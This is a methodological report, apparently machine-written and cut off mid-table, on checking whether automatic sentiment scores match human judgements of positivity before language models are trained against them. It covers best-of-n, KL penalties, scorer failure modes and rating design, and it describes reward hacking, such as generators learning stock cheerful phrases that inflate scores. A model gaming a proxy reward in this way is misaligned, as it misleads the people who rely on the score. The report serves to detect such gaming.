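# Do Automated Sentiment Scores Match Human Judgements of Positivity in Generated Text? Validating a Proxy Metric Before Optimising Against It

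## The question and the terms it needs

Sentiment analysis automatically estimates how positive or negative a text is. People built it to sort text such as product reviews and survey answers by opinion. Researchers also use it as a reward when training language models. They score a model's writing for positivity and train the model to write text that scores higher. The score alone cannot show whether human readers also find the new text more positive, so that has to be tested.

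Take a team that wants its language model to write happier stories. The team collects a few hundred story openings, has the model continue each one, and runs the continuations through an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier, which returns a number between 0 and 1 for each. The average is 0.50. The team trains the model to raise that number, repeats the test on openings that played no part in the training, gets 0.98, and reports that the model now writes happier stories. (The figures are invented. The procedure is common.)

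The team measured a classifier's average score on two sets of text, but claimed that readers would find the second set happier than the first. That claim could easily be true, but it rests on the untested assumption that the classifier's score still tracks readers' judgements when the text comes from a model trained to raise that score.

Using fresh openings does not help with this problem. It guards against overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones by the same measure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on this kind of training, separates overfitting from over-optimisation, where the model does improve on the training measure, even on new examples, but the measure no longer reflects the goal. The team would get a score of 0.98 on unseen openings whether or not the stories were happier.

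The *generator* is the language model that writes the text. A *sentiment scorer* is any automatic method that gives a text a positivity number, whether it is a list of happy and sad words, a trained classifier or a prompted language model. *Human positivity* is how positive human raters judge a text to be under stated instructions. The definition includes the instructions because raters reading a war story in which everyone comes home will give different answers to "does this story end well?" and "is the language of this story cheerful?"

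The *target* is the quantity the team wants, here positivity as judged by humans. The *proxy* is the quantity the team measures or optimises in its place, here the classifier's score. The *base model* and the *tuned model* are the generator before and after training. *Overoptimisation* is optimising a proxy past the point where the target stops improving or gets worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) call the target a "gold" reward, which encodes human preferences and is unobserved. Their proxy is fitted to limited data, and they call the base model the base policy.

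### From a score to a reward

Reward training repeats a loop many thousands of times. The generator writes continuations, the scorer gives each a number, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make the word choices in high-scoring continuations more likely and those in low-scoring ones less likely. In the benchmark version from *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), the generator (GPT-2, an early OpenAI model) receives up to 64 tokens, or word pieces, of an IMDb film review and writes 48 more, and a sentiment classifier supplies the reward. A later method, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), does not use this loop. In that paper's sentiment experiment, the classifier picks the more positive of two continuations, and training raises the probability of the pick relative to the other. Both methods give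 the generator only a number or a ranking, not a description of happiness, so training reinforces whatever habit raises the score, whether that is a warmer plot or a stock phrase. In *RRHF* (2023), which introduced another ranking-based method, a generator trained without a penalty for drifting from the base model learned to write reviews such as "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone."

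Best-of-n raises the score without changing the model's weights. The team draws n texts from the base model for the same opening, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1 this is just the base model, and as n grows the average score of the kept text goes up. How much readers gain depends on the scorer. If its scores were unrelated to how happy the stories were, best-of-16 would give readers stories no happier on average than the base model's. A large n also increases the risk of selecting poor texts that the scorer rates highly, as Sriraman and Block (2026) describe in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. A larger sample is more likely to include texts that the scorer badly overrates, and keeping the highest score favours them. They also prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n does very well, provided the scorer usually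 orders pairs of ordinary base-model texts correctly, so the risk is a reason to choose n carefully rather than to abandon the method.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the tuned model has moved from the base model. Take texts that the tuned model writes. For each, divide its probability under the tuned model by its probability under the base model, take the natural logarithm, and average:

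D(tuned ‖ base) = average over tuned-model texts of log [ p_tuned(text) / p_base(text) ]

Divergence is measured in nats and is zero for two identical models. If every text the tuned model writes is ten times likelier under the tuned model than under the base model, the divergence is log 10, about 2.3 nats. Best-of-n also has a divergence, since choosing the top text is in effect sampling from a new model. Many papers compute it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n gets. For stories the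 formula is usually close, because a generator hardly ever writes the same story twice.

The usual training objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the generator near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and also stops the output collapsing into a few high-scoring answers. The penalty is needed partly because nobody knows how the scorer behaves on unfamiliar text.

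KL divergence is easy to over-interpret, though. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the output and to make it worse, and they warn against using it to compare how much different methods have optimised. They also point out that a very small, well-chosen change to a model could alter its behaviour a great deal. Papers also measure it differently. Rafailov and colleagues sum it over the whole text, while *PITA* (2025), which steers a generator during sampling, reports it per token. A value of 3 nats therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

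### Three questions inside "agreement"

Someone who says that a sentiment scorer "agrees with humans" may be answering any of these:

1. On single texts, does the scorer give higher numbers to the stories that raters find more positive? This is item-level agreement.
2. Across generators, do scorer and raters produce the same ranking once each has averaged over many stories? This is system-level agreement.
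3. When training against the scorer raises the score, does human positivity rise as well?

The answers come apart in practice. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which users had already voted. The study concerns general preference and not positivity, but it measures agreement on single verdicts and on rankings from the same data. For single verdicts it uses Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the ranking of nine chatbots it uses Kendall's tau, where 1 is an identical order. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a kappa of only 0.27 and a tau of 0.89, which means that it put 2 of the 36 possible pairs of chatbots in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, or 15 pairs wrong. So a judge that often differs from the voters on single answers can still rank generators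 well, because unsystematic errors wash out in an average, or it can rank them badly. (Each pair of answers had one vote from one user, and people differ, so the low kappas partly reflect noise in the votes.)

The training question is formally a ranking of two generators, base and tuned, but the tuned one was optimised against the scorer. A scorer can rank ten independently built generators correctly and still misplace an eleventh that somebody produced by searching for high scores.

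Two lines of invented numbers show how complete the separation can be. Raters mark each story out of 7.

| | Scores of three stories | Raters' marks | Mean score | Mean mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 2, 4, 6 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Tuned model | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.98 | 3 |

Within each line, the scorer orders the stories exactly as the raters do, so the correlation is 1. A team that checked the scorer on base-model stories before training, or on tuned-model stories afterwards, would have found no fault with it. Yet the score nearly doubled between the two lines while human-rated positivity fell by a full mark. This could happen if the tuned model had learned to pack every story with cheerful words, which the scorer rates close to its maximum and readers do not. The team would see the fall only by comparing the raters' marks between the two lines.

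Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, formally define the same separation. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the base model's behaviour, and reward hacking as the case where optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base model's. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, a designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed, which is sensible as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. In that simulator and three other realistic settings, including the training of a language model on human feedback, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base model, but optimisation broke the correlation and left the true reward below its starting point. The story team's claim could be false even without reward hacking in this sense, because human positivity would only have to fail to rise. Laidlaw and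 colleagues also prove that the stronger the correlation is, the less closely training has to hold the tuned model to the base model to secure a real improvement.

Agreement on single texts can also mislead before the generator has changed. An opening at a graveside leads to gloomy stories and an opening at a birthday party to cheerful ones. Both the scores and the human ratings reflect this difference, which raises the correlation over all the stories. Best-of-n, however, chooses among continuations of the same opening. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 chatbot prompts with GPT-5 as the scorer. The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 over all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. When the scorer chose the best of four answers, it captured 21% of the gain that perfect choice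 would have brought over random choice. Coarse scoring contributed to the problem, since GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values and tied on two thirds of the pairs. Landesberg studied selection with a fixed scorer and not training, but reward training also relies on differences between answers to the same prompt, so there is little reason to expect it to avoid the problem.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) provides early evidence that automated sentiment scores are a worse training signal than human choices. In its story-continuation experiment, raters preferred a generator trained on human choices to one trained on a review classifier in 77% of contexts.

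### Why sentiment became the test case

Researchers test preference-optimisation methods on sentiment mostly because automated scoring is cheap. Rafailov and colleagues compared their method with its rivals over 22 training runs and evaluated the generator after every 100 steps of each. No budget for human raters would cover that, but a classifier can do it routinely. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) needed a language model to judge its dialogue and summarisation tests, but not its positive-text test, where it treated a ready-made sentiment classifier as ground truth. Sentiment is also easy to explain, and anyone who can read a film review can check the result, whereas checking a proof or a medical summary takes expertise.

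That last advantage only matters if somebody reads the generated text. In the experiments above, the classifier usually defines the true reward, so there is no gap between proxy and target for a reader to find. This is reasonable for comparing training algorithms, where the aim is to learn which method raises a known number most for a given KL divergence, whatever that number measures. Rafailov and colleagues state openly that they use the classifier this way, and note that the true reward is unknown outside such a test. Their human study tests GPT-4's judgements of summaries, while their sentiment result relies on the classifier.

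Papers differ in what they say a sentiment score measures, which causes trouble. *RRHF* reports that training aligned its generator with "the preference of the reward model", which is exactly what a higher score shows. *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the average positive score "to measure alignment effectiveness", and its scorer is a classifier fine-tuned on tweets but applied to film reviews. *Cal-DPO* (2024) calls its classifier's output the "oracle reward" and, one sentence later, a proxy for an unknown true reward. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) expects its classifier to be a "strong and reliable" predictor because it was trained on IMDb reviews. That expectation is fair for reviews that people wrote, but it does not obviously hold for text generated to score well.

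The set-up is still in use. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026), which steers a generator by editing its internal activations, plots the same kind of sentiment reward against KL divergence for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on 2,048 test prompts. It also counts empty outputs, which made up 3.6% of the generated reviews at one setting of one method.

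## How sentiment models score a story and where they misread it

Word lists, trained classifiers and prompted language models all make errors when scoring stories, and many of these errors come from how each method produces its score.

### Word lists

Hutto and Gilbert (2014) designed VADER, the best-known word list, for social media posts. They collected over 9,000 candidate words, emoticons and slang terms and had ten people rate each one, without context, from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They dropped entries that averaged zero or on which the raters disagreed widely, leaving about 7,500. "Good" has a value of 1.9, "great" 3.1, "okay" 0.9 and "horrible" −2.5.

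Five rules adjust these values for context. To find the size of some adjustments, Hutto and Gilbert wrote variations of the same tweets and had 30 people rate them. One exclamation mark or a word such as "extremely" made a tweet about 0.29 points more intense, and capital letters added 0.73. The word "but" halves the values before it and raises those after it by 50%. For negation, VADER checks the three words before each listed word, which Hutto and Gilbert found catches nearly 90% of the cases where a negation flips the meaning.

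The paper leaves out two numbers that a user needs: how much a negation changes a value, and how the total becomes a score between −1 and 1. Both are in the code that ships with NLTK, a popular Python toolkit for language processing. There Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, multiply a negated value by −0.74, which makes "not good" worth −1.4. They then convert the total s like this:

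score = s / √(s² + 15)

Word scores totalling 10 give a final score of 0.93, and a total of 20 gives 0.98, so twice as much cheerful language adds only 0.05. Tweets are usually too short to reach such totals, but a story of a few hundred words easily can, since six uses of "good" already add up to 11.4. Long stories therefore cluster near −1 and +1, where the score hardly separates a pleasant story from an ecstatic one, which is also a calibration fault.

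In *VLBiasBench*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) used VADER to score stories that AI models had written about people in pictures, and most of the stories scored above zero. Hutto and Gilbert count anything above 0.05 as positive and anything below −0.05 as negative, but Wang and colleagues moved the cut-offs to 0.5 and −0.3 so that neutral stories would not count as positive. That is reasonable for ranking a fixed set of models, but training a generator changes the texts it produces, and cut-offs that suit the base model's stories may not suit the tuned model's.

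Two details of the NLTK code matter much more for a story than for a tweet. The "but" rule uses only the first "but" in the text. If it comes in the second sentence, the code boosts every value in the rest of the story by half. The code also looks up a repeated word's context at its first occurrence. If a story begins with "she was not happy" and ends with "she was happy", the code negates both uses of "happy". Scoring each sentence separately mostly avoids both problems, and PyPI's package description, *vader sentiment*, mentions breaking novels into sentences in this way.

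### Trained classifiers

A classifier splits the text into tokens, and a neural network such as BERT (an early language model from Google) turns them into a list of numbers that represents the whole text. A final layer reduces that list to a single number z, the logit, which can take any value. The sigmoid function converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability p of 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, 4 gives 0.98 and 8 gives 0.9997. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network until p is high for texts that people labelled positive and low for texts they labelled negative.

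A classifier's score estimates how likely a text is to be labelled positive, not how positive it is. A mildly pleasant sentence can score close to 1 because nobody would label it negative. Bizzoni and Feldkamp's *Sentiment Analysis for Literary Texts* gives examples from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Two readers with literature degrees rated all 1,923 sentences of the novel on a ten-point scale, and six automated scorers rated the same sentences. DistilBERT, a small classifier trained on film-review sentences, gave "Bed will be a great thing" 0.9996, while the readers' average was 7.5. For the six very high-scoring sentences that Bizzoni and Feldkamp list, DistilBERT's scores range from 0.997 to 1.000 and the readers' ratings from 6.5 to 8.

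Many classifiers have a third label, neutral, and then somebody has to turn three probabilities into one score. Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, describe a common method. If the most probable label is positive, the score is its probability. If it is negative, the score is minus its probability. If it is neutral, the score is 0. This makes the score jump. With probabilities of 0.40 for positive, 0.39 for neutral and 0.21 for negative, the score is 0.40. Move 0.02 from positive to neutral and it drops to 0. Lyngbaek and colleagues found that such scores cluster at zero and at the two extremes, with parts of the range almost unused. (Subtracting the negative probability from the positive one would remove the jump, though not the tendency towards extreme probabilities.)

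There are classifiers that produce a graded score from the start. Lyngbaek and colleagues take 204 positive and 168 negative sentences from literature, represent each as a list of numbers, and find the direction that leads from the average negative sentence to the average positive one. A new sentence's score is its position along that direction. Suslov and Hashimoto (2026), in *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model*, keep the usual network but train it on a ten-point scale. The network produces one number s, and training also sets nine rising thresholds θ₁ to θ₉ between the ten levels:

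P(rating above k) = σ(s − θₖ), for k = 1 to 9

score = 1 + the sum of the nine probabilities

Here σ is the sigmoid function from above. If s lies far above the first five thresholds and far below the other four, the score is close to 6. A mild sentence can therefore get a mild score, which training a classifier on two labels does not specifically encourage.

Training data causes a separate problem because the labels on film and product reviews record the reviewer's verdict. A reviewer may call a film "devastating" while recommending it, or "sweet" without recommending it. The classifier learns which words go with a good verdict, but a story team uses it to measure whether a story's events and tone are happy. Lyngbaek and colleagues also point out that literature relies less on emotional vocabulary than social media does and more on concrete descriptions of objects and situations, which classifiers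 trained on other kinds of text often miss.

### Prompted language models

A prompted scorer is a general-purpose language model with an instruction to rate the text. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) gives one such instruction for rating metaphors that people had made up about AI. It describes each level of a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and reserves 3 for neutral, balanced or ambivalent texts. It tells the model to score the portrayal in the text rather than its own beliefs, and to return a short excerpt as evidence. As a check, a psychology student labelled 100 of the 507 metaphors. When the student had given two metaphors different labels, the scorer put them in the same order as the student 80% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and the quality rated. With only one annotator, we cannot distinguish the scorer's errors from the student's own habits. An instruction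 for stories would also have to specify details such as whose feelings count and whether the ending matters more than the rest.

The same text can get a different score when the rating scale changes. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tests this on political leaning, toxicity and sentiment. It distinguishes shifts in the number, after scores are converted to a common range, from shifts big enough to change what the score means, for example from neutral to positive. Letting open models reason for longer can reduce these shifts. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared different scales and found that language models and people agreed best on a scale from 0 to 5.

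The evidence on prompt wording is mixed. *An overview of model uncertainty and variability in LLM-based sentiment analysis* (2025) warns that small changes in wording can significantly change sentiment predictions, and recommends combining several prompts. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that more detailed prompts helped with toxicity but made little difference to sentiment. Only 3% of the sentiment designs had an average error above 0.5, against 83% of the toxicity designs. These findings are compatible, because a change of wording may flip the predictions for individual borderline texts and still leave the average error small. Borderline cases matter more for a reward that compares two similar stories than for an average.

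Ratings also vary between runs and often tie. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models rate the same answers ten times each, and even the steadiest models gave their most common rating only 70–80% of the time. On a five-point scale, one 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the better of two answers strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it tied on over 40%. These are older open models, and they were rating answer quality, not positivity. Still, if a reward model gives two stories the same score, that score provides no training signal for favouring one over the other.

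A common remedy is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Suppose the model gives one story a 10% chance of a 3, 60% of a 4 and 30% of a 5. The weighted average is 4.2. For a second story the chances are 30%, 60% and 10%, and the average is 3.8. The most likely rating is 4 for both stories, so without averaging they would usually tie. These probabilities are not available for some commercial models, but the team can instead ask for a rating many times and average the answers, at a higher cost.

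Repeated ratings from one model do not replace ratings from a group of readers, however. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o rated emotional words and pictures in twenty separate runs, instructed to use the full scale. Its ratings varied less between runs than human ratings vary between people. The study also dropped any item that triggered a model's content filter. Doing this with stories would mostly remove violent ones. If the base model writes more of those than the tuned model, the base model's average score would look too high, and the comparison would understate the tuned model's improvement.

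### From sentence scores to a story score

The team can give a story a single score in three simple ways: average the scores of all its sentences, score only the last sentence, or score the whole text at once. The two invented stories below were scored by hand with the NLTK version of VADER. The only words in them that appear in VADER's lexicon are "good", "okay" and "horrible".

| | Anna's story | Ben's story |
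|---|---|---|
| Text | Anna's journey was not good. The inn was horrible. But supper at home was good. | Ben's journey was good. The inn was okay. Supper at home was horrible. |
| Sentence scores | −0.34, −0.54, 0.59 | 0.44, 0.23, −0.54 |
| Mean of sentences | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Last sentence | 0.59 | −0.54 |
| Whole text | −0.72 | 0.08 |

The mean puts Ben's story slightly ahead, because two of his three sentences are positive. The last sentence puts Anna's story far ahead. Scoring the whole text puts Ben's story far ahead, but only because the code mishandles repeated words. The first "good" in Anna's story follows "not", so the code also negates the "good" that describes the supper, and the "but" rule then enlarges the error. If the code treated the second "good" correctly, Anna's story would score 0.23, higher than Ben's.

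The right rule depends on what the raters are asked. If the question is "does this story end well?", it makes sense to score the ending, preferably the last paragraph rather than the last sentence, because many stories close on a neutral line like "He shut the door." If the question is "is the language of this story cheerful?", the mean is a better fit. Asking raters one question and using the rule suited to the other will itself cause disagreement between the scores and the ratings.

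Literary researchers often plot every sentence score in order, which gives a curve of the story's ups and downs. They usually smooth the curve to remove the noise of single sentences. Lyngbaek and colleagues warn that smoothing tends to pull the curve towards neutral when the scores cluster at zero and the extremes. A curve shows where a story turns, but a reward has to be a single number, so the team still has to decide which parts of the curve count towards it.

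### Words that point the wrong way

Teams can look for errors by writing short texts with an obvious right answer. CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, uses three kinds of test: simple cases with a known answer, edits that should leave the score unchanged, and edits that should move it in a known direction. The examples below are invented, except those from Hemingway.

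Negation is the easiest error to test. In "There was no joy in the house", the NLTK version of VADER scores "joy" as positive because "no" is missing from its list of negations. In "The news was not just good", it scores "good" as negative because "not" comes two words earlier. Bizzoni and Feldkamp found that Syuzhet, a word list made for literature, scored Hemingway's "I am not lucky" and "I do not care" as positive. A team can test a scorer by taking 50 plainly positive sentences, adding a negation to each, and counting how often the score doesn't fall. Some of the negations should be several words away from the word they affect, as in "She did not, whatever her letters claimed, feel happy."

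Irony is harder because the clue may be in a different sentence. "What a great day," said Tom, looking at the hole where his roof had been. Nearly every reader takes that as a complaint, but a word list scores "great" as 3.1. If the hole is mentioned in the previous sentence instead, a method that scores one sentence at a time can't detect the irony, however good the model. A suitable test keeps the remark but has Tom looking at a hole in one version and at a finished roof in the other. The second version should score clearly higher.

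Sentiment models can also mistake a sentence's topic for its tone. Suslov and Hashimoto used Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, to label 10,889 sentences from novels. They noticed that it tended to score sentences about violence, death and crime too negatively, even when the context was positive. They give no error rate, so the size of the problem is unknown, but even a recent language model can make a mistake that people usually associate with word lists. Any smaller classifier trained on such labels also learns the mistake. A useful test is to compare the scores for "The doctor told her the cancer was gone" and "The teacher told her the exam was over". The first should not score lower.

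A generator trained against a scorer with this fault could raise its score by avoiding illness, war and crime, even if readers find stories of recovery and rescue happier than stories in which no one is in danger.

Some sentences contain both positive and negative words. Hemingway's old man hits a fish "on the head for kindness". DistilBERT gave this sentence −0.97, and VADER gave it +0.46, probably because of "kindness". The two readers also disagreed, giving it 6 and 2. A sentence like this is a poor test of a scorer because there is no agreed answer to compare the score with.

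### Feelings that the words leave out

Much of the feeling in fiction comes from events. In one of Hemingway's sentences, a boy takes an old army blanket from the bed and spreads it over the sleeping man's shoulders. Readers found this very positive, although it contains no emotional word. Bizzoni and Feldkamp looked for sentences that readers found clearly positive or negative but that VADER, Syuzhet and a classifier trained on tweets all scored within 0.1 of neutral on a scale from −1 to 1. They found 81, about 12% of the 687 sentences in which readers saw some feeling. Each scorer must have missed at least 81, since a sentence counted only if all three missed it. These sentences used calmer and slightly more concrete words than those on which scorers and readers agreed.

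The novel is famous for its understatement, so 12% may be too high for ordinary fiction. A team can find the rate for its own texts by scoring sentences that describe happy and sad events without emotional words, such as "The letter from the school said yes" and "He set the table for two, then took one plate away". If the scorer puts most of them near neutral, it will reward a generator much more for naming feelings than for showing them.

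The opposite error occurs when pleasant language hides a mixed picture. For *REGARD* (2026), people and two language models rated how positively AI-generated texts portrayed various people, groups and events. On a scale from 0 to 1, the language models gave one text about Uzbeks in Kazakhstan an average of 0.90, while the human raters gave it 0.43. The study attributes the gap to diplomatic phrasing that hid an ambivalence people noticed. It picked this case because the disagreement was large, so the case does not show how often the error occurs. For this report, it is still more worrying than the blanket example, because the text was AI-generated and the error made the score too high. A team can test for this error by rewriting an unhappy scene in polite, upbeat language, keeping every event the same, and having readers confirm that the scene is still unhappy.

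### Order and point of view

Many good stories keep their characters miserable for most of their length and then rescue them. Averaging the sentence scores gives such stories a low score, as Anna's story showed, and the longer the trouble lasts, the less a happy ending raises the average. A team can test for this with pairs of stories that put the same events in a different order. "Maria lost the farm. Years later she won it back" should score higher than "Maria won the farm back. Years later she lost it." Their mean sentence scores will barely differ, because the same few words largely determine both. A language model prompted with the whole text can in principle tell them apart, and the team can use the same pairs to check whether it does.

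Dialogue can also mislead sentiment models, because most score spoken words and narration alike, and a character may be cheerful when the story gives the reader every reason not to be. In Hemingway's novel, the old man, who has caught nothing for a long time, says that tomorrow will be a good day with this current. DistilBERT gave the sentence 0.9991, while the readers gave it 6.5 out of 10, a little above neutral. A stronger test is to follow "'We'll be home by Christmas,' said the captain" with either "They were" or "None of them were" and compare the scores. If they are about the same, the captain's optimism is outweighing the narration. Scoring a story with and without its dialogue quickly shows how much of a high score comes from what characters say.

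### Names and identity terms

The name of a character should not affect how happy a story is. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested this in their 2018 audit of two hundred English sentiment systems. They used sentence templates with a slot for a person and a slot for an emotional word, so that two sentences could differ in the person alone. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Beyond English*, cite the audit as evidence of gender and racial bias in English systems, and extend its templates to German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. In one English pair, a conversation with "that boy" or "that girl" was irritating. They subtract one score from the other and average over thousands of pairs:

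bias = average of (score with the first group − score with the second group)

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested classifiers trained on Amazon reviews by changing the person mentioned in a sentence and comparing the labels, which ran from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). On average, classifiers built on BERT were less biased than an older type that only counts words. The BERT versions changed labels more often, but the changes were smaller, and some went in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average. The older German classifier sometimes went from very positive to very negative when the person changed from a member of the majority to a member of a minority. Because the average can miss such changes, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also count how often each label turns into each other label, and a team should do the same. The bias was sometimes against men, so it is worth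 testing for bias in both directions.

A story team can do this with its own texts by replacing the names in a few hundred stories and scoring them again. Even a small difference deserves attention if the scorer will be used as a reward, because a generator that chooses its own characters can raise its score by using the favoured names. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues stress that finding no difference does not rule out bias, since a test can only find the biases it is designed to detect. They also recommend using several paraphrases of each template, because results can depend on the exact wording.

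### Length and cut-off endings

Most classifiers in the BERT family accept at most 512 tokens, which is somewhat under 400 English words. Standard software often cuts off the rest without an error message. A classifier that receives only the first half of a story can miss a rescue in the second half, and the team will still see a normal-looking score. The team can check for this in a few minutes by writing a happy and a tragic ending for the same long story and seeing whether the score changes. If it does not, the team can score the story in sections, but must then choose again how to combine the scores.

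Length also affects scorers that have no input limit. VADER, for example, adds up word values. A story with a total of 3 scores 0.61, but the same story pasted in twice has a total of 6 and scores 0.84, even though its content is no more positive. Comparing texts of different lengths is therefore risky, and the texts generators produce often differ in length from human texts and from one another.

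Ha and O'Donoghue's 2024 paper, *Comparing Human and Machine Generated Text for Sentiment*, shows the difficulty. They scored answers that people and ChatGPT gave to the same questions, using VADER and TextBlob, another tool that uses a word list. TextBlob averages the values of the words it recognises instead of adding them up, so its scores do not grow with length as VADER's do. Each cell of this table gives the figure for human answers first, then the figure for ChatGPT.

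| Subject | Average words | VADER score | TextBlob score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 82, 196 | 0.34, 0.08 | 0.14, 0.12 |
| Finance | 176, 233 | 0.46, 0.74 | 0.10, 0.12 |
| Open questions | 31, 356 | 0.11, 0.38 | 0.05, 0.09 |
| Computing (Wikipedia) | 193, 183 | 0.49, 0.67 | 0.05, 0.07 |

Ha and O'Donoghue conclude that machine text tends to be slightly more positive and that the two tools, VADER and TextBlob, agree poorly. On these averages, the tools do agree on direction, as both rate ChatGPT higher on three subjects and lower on medicine. But VADER's differences are roughly 7 to 14 times as large as TextBlob's, so the change in positivity looks substantial with VADER and almost nonexistent with TextBlob.

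Length probably explains part of this. On the open questions, the human answers averaged 31 words, and an answer that short may contain few or no listed words, which keeps its score near zero. ChatGPT's answers were more than ten times as long. In medicine, their VADER scores had a standard deviation of 0.79, which on a scale from −1 to 1 is high enough to mean that most answers scored near one end or the other. But length cannot explain everything, because ChatGPT's answers on computing were slightly shorter than the human ones and still scored higher on both tools.

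The study also covers fiction. Ha and O'Donoghue took 169 short texts from psychology experiments and had Llama 2, an open model from Meta, write a matching story for each. VADER again scored the machine stories heavily at the positive end, while TextBlob found them only slightly more positive than the human texts. The paper reports that the human texts were longer on average (254 words against 160) but later describes the machine texts as longer, so we cannot correct for length. Its significance tests also need care, because it prints the same test statistic, −6.9308, for three different subjects, which looks like a copying error. The comparison shows that the choice of tool can change how large a difference looks, but it cannot show which tool is closer to human judgement because nobody asked people to rate the texts.

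### Text that makes no sense

A scorer can give a high mark to text that nobody would read as a story. "Good good good good" scores 0.89 in VADER, more than any sentence about Anna or Ben. Scorers that add up word values almost entirely ignore word order, so shuffling the words of a happy story changes its score only where a negation, an intensifier or a "but" moves. Classifiers and language models do take order into account, but a classifier's training set of real reviews contains little nonsense, so the classifier doesn't learn how to score it.

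A team can test whether a scorer detects incoherent text by shuffling the words of its happiest stories, repeating one cheerful sentence twenty times, or joining the first half of one story to the second half of another. The right positivity score for such a text is unclear, and raters may reasonably refuse to give one. But if the scorer still returns 0.95, the team also needs a separate check that the text makes sense, because a generator rewarded only for positivity could score highly without writing a story.

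## How to collect human judgements of positivity

To find out how often a scorer makes these errors, a team needs ratings from people, and the ratings depend heavily on the question.

### What to ask

Here is an invented story:

"The flood took Rosa's farm, her barn and both her horses. She was rude to everyone who came to help. In March the insurance paid, and she bought a better farm upriver."

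A team could ask raters at least five things about it, each on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive).

| Aspect | Instruction | Plausible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Over the whole story, how badly or well do things go for the characters? | 3 |
| Tone | Ignoring what happens, how gloomy or cheerful is the language? | 4 |
| Ending | How bad or good is the main character's situation when the story stops? | 6 |
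| View of a character | How bad or good a person does Rosa seem? | 2 |
| Effect on the reader | How bad or good would an average reader feel after this story? | 3 to 5, depending on whether the reader minds that Rosa prospers |

A rater who sees only "How positive is this story?" has to guess whether the team means its events or its tone. Raters could reasonably give the same story marks from 2 to 6, and the team could easily blame carelessness for disagreement that the vague question caused. The question should match the claim the team hopes to make. A team that wants to report happier plots should ask about events, and one that wants to report more cheerful prose should ask about tone.

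Mohammad (2016), in *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation*, lists kinds of sentence that raters label inconsistently when they can only choose between positive, negative and neutral. "The war has created millions of refugees" describes something terrible but gives no hint of the speaker's feelings. A report that France beat Germany is good or bad news depending on the reader. His simpler questionnaire asks what kind of language the speaker uses, with separate answers for sarcasm and for a mix of positive and negative language. Stories need the mixed answer too, because without it a story with a wedding and a funeral gets the same 4 as a story about buying envelopes. He also warns that raters may not understand long instructions or bother with them, so asking all five questions at once is probably a mistake.

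*EmoBank* (Buechel and Hahn, 2022) compared two ways of asking people to rate emotion in about 10,000 English sentences. For each sentence, five people judged the writer's emotion and five judged the emotion it would evoke in an average reader. For positivity, individual ratings correlated with the average at 0.74 for the reader question and 0.70 for the writer question. The reader ratings were also further from neutral. These results favour asking about the reader, though the difference is small and the sentences came from blogs, letters and newspapers as well as fiction.

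### Ratings, pairs and four-way choices

Raters can give each story a mark, say which of two stories is more positive, or pick the most and least positive of four. The last method, called best–worst scaling, is efficient because one answer orders five of the six pairs. If A is the most positive and D the least, only the order of B and C remains unknown. A story's score is the share of its appearances in which raters chose it as most positive, minus the share in which they chose it as least positive.

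For 200 stories, the formats cost roughly this much:

| Format | Answers | Stories read | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks from five raters | 1,000 | 1,000 | How positive each story is, and each generator's average |
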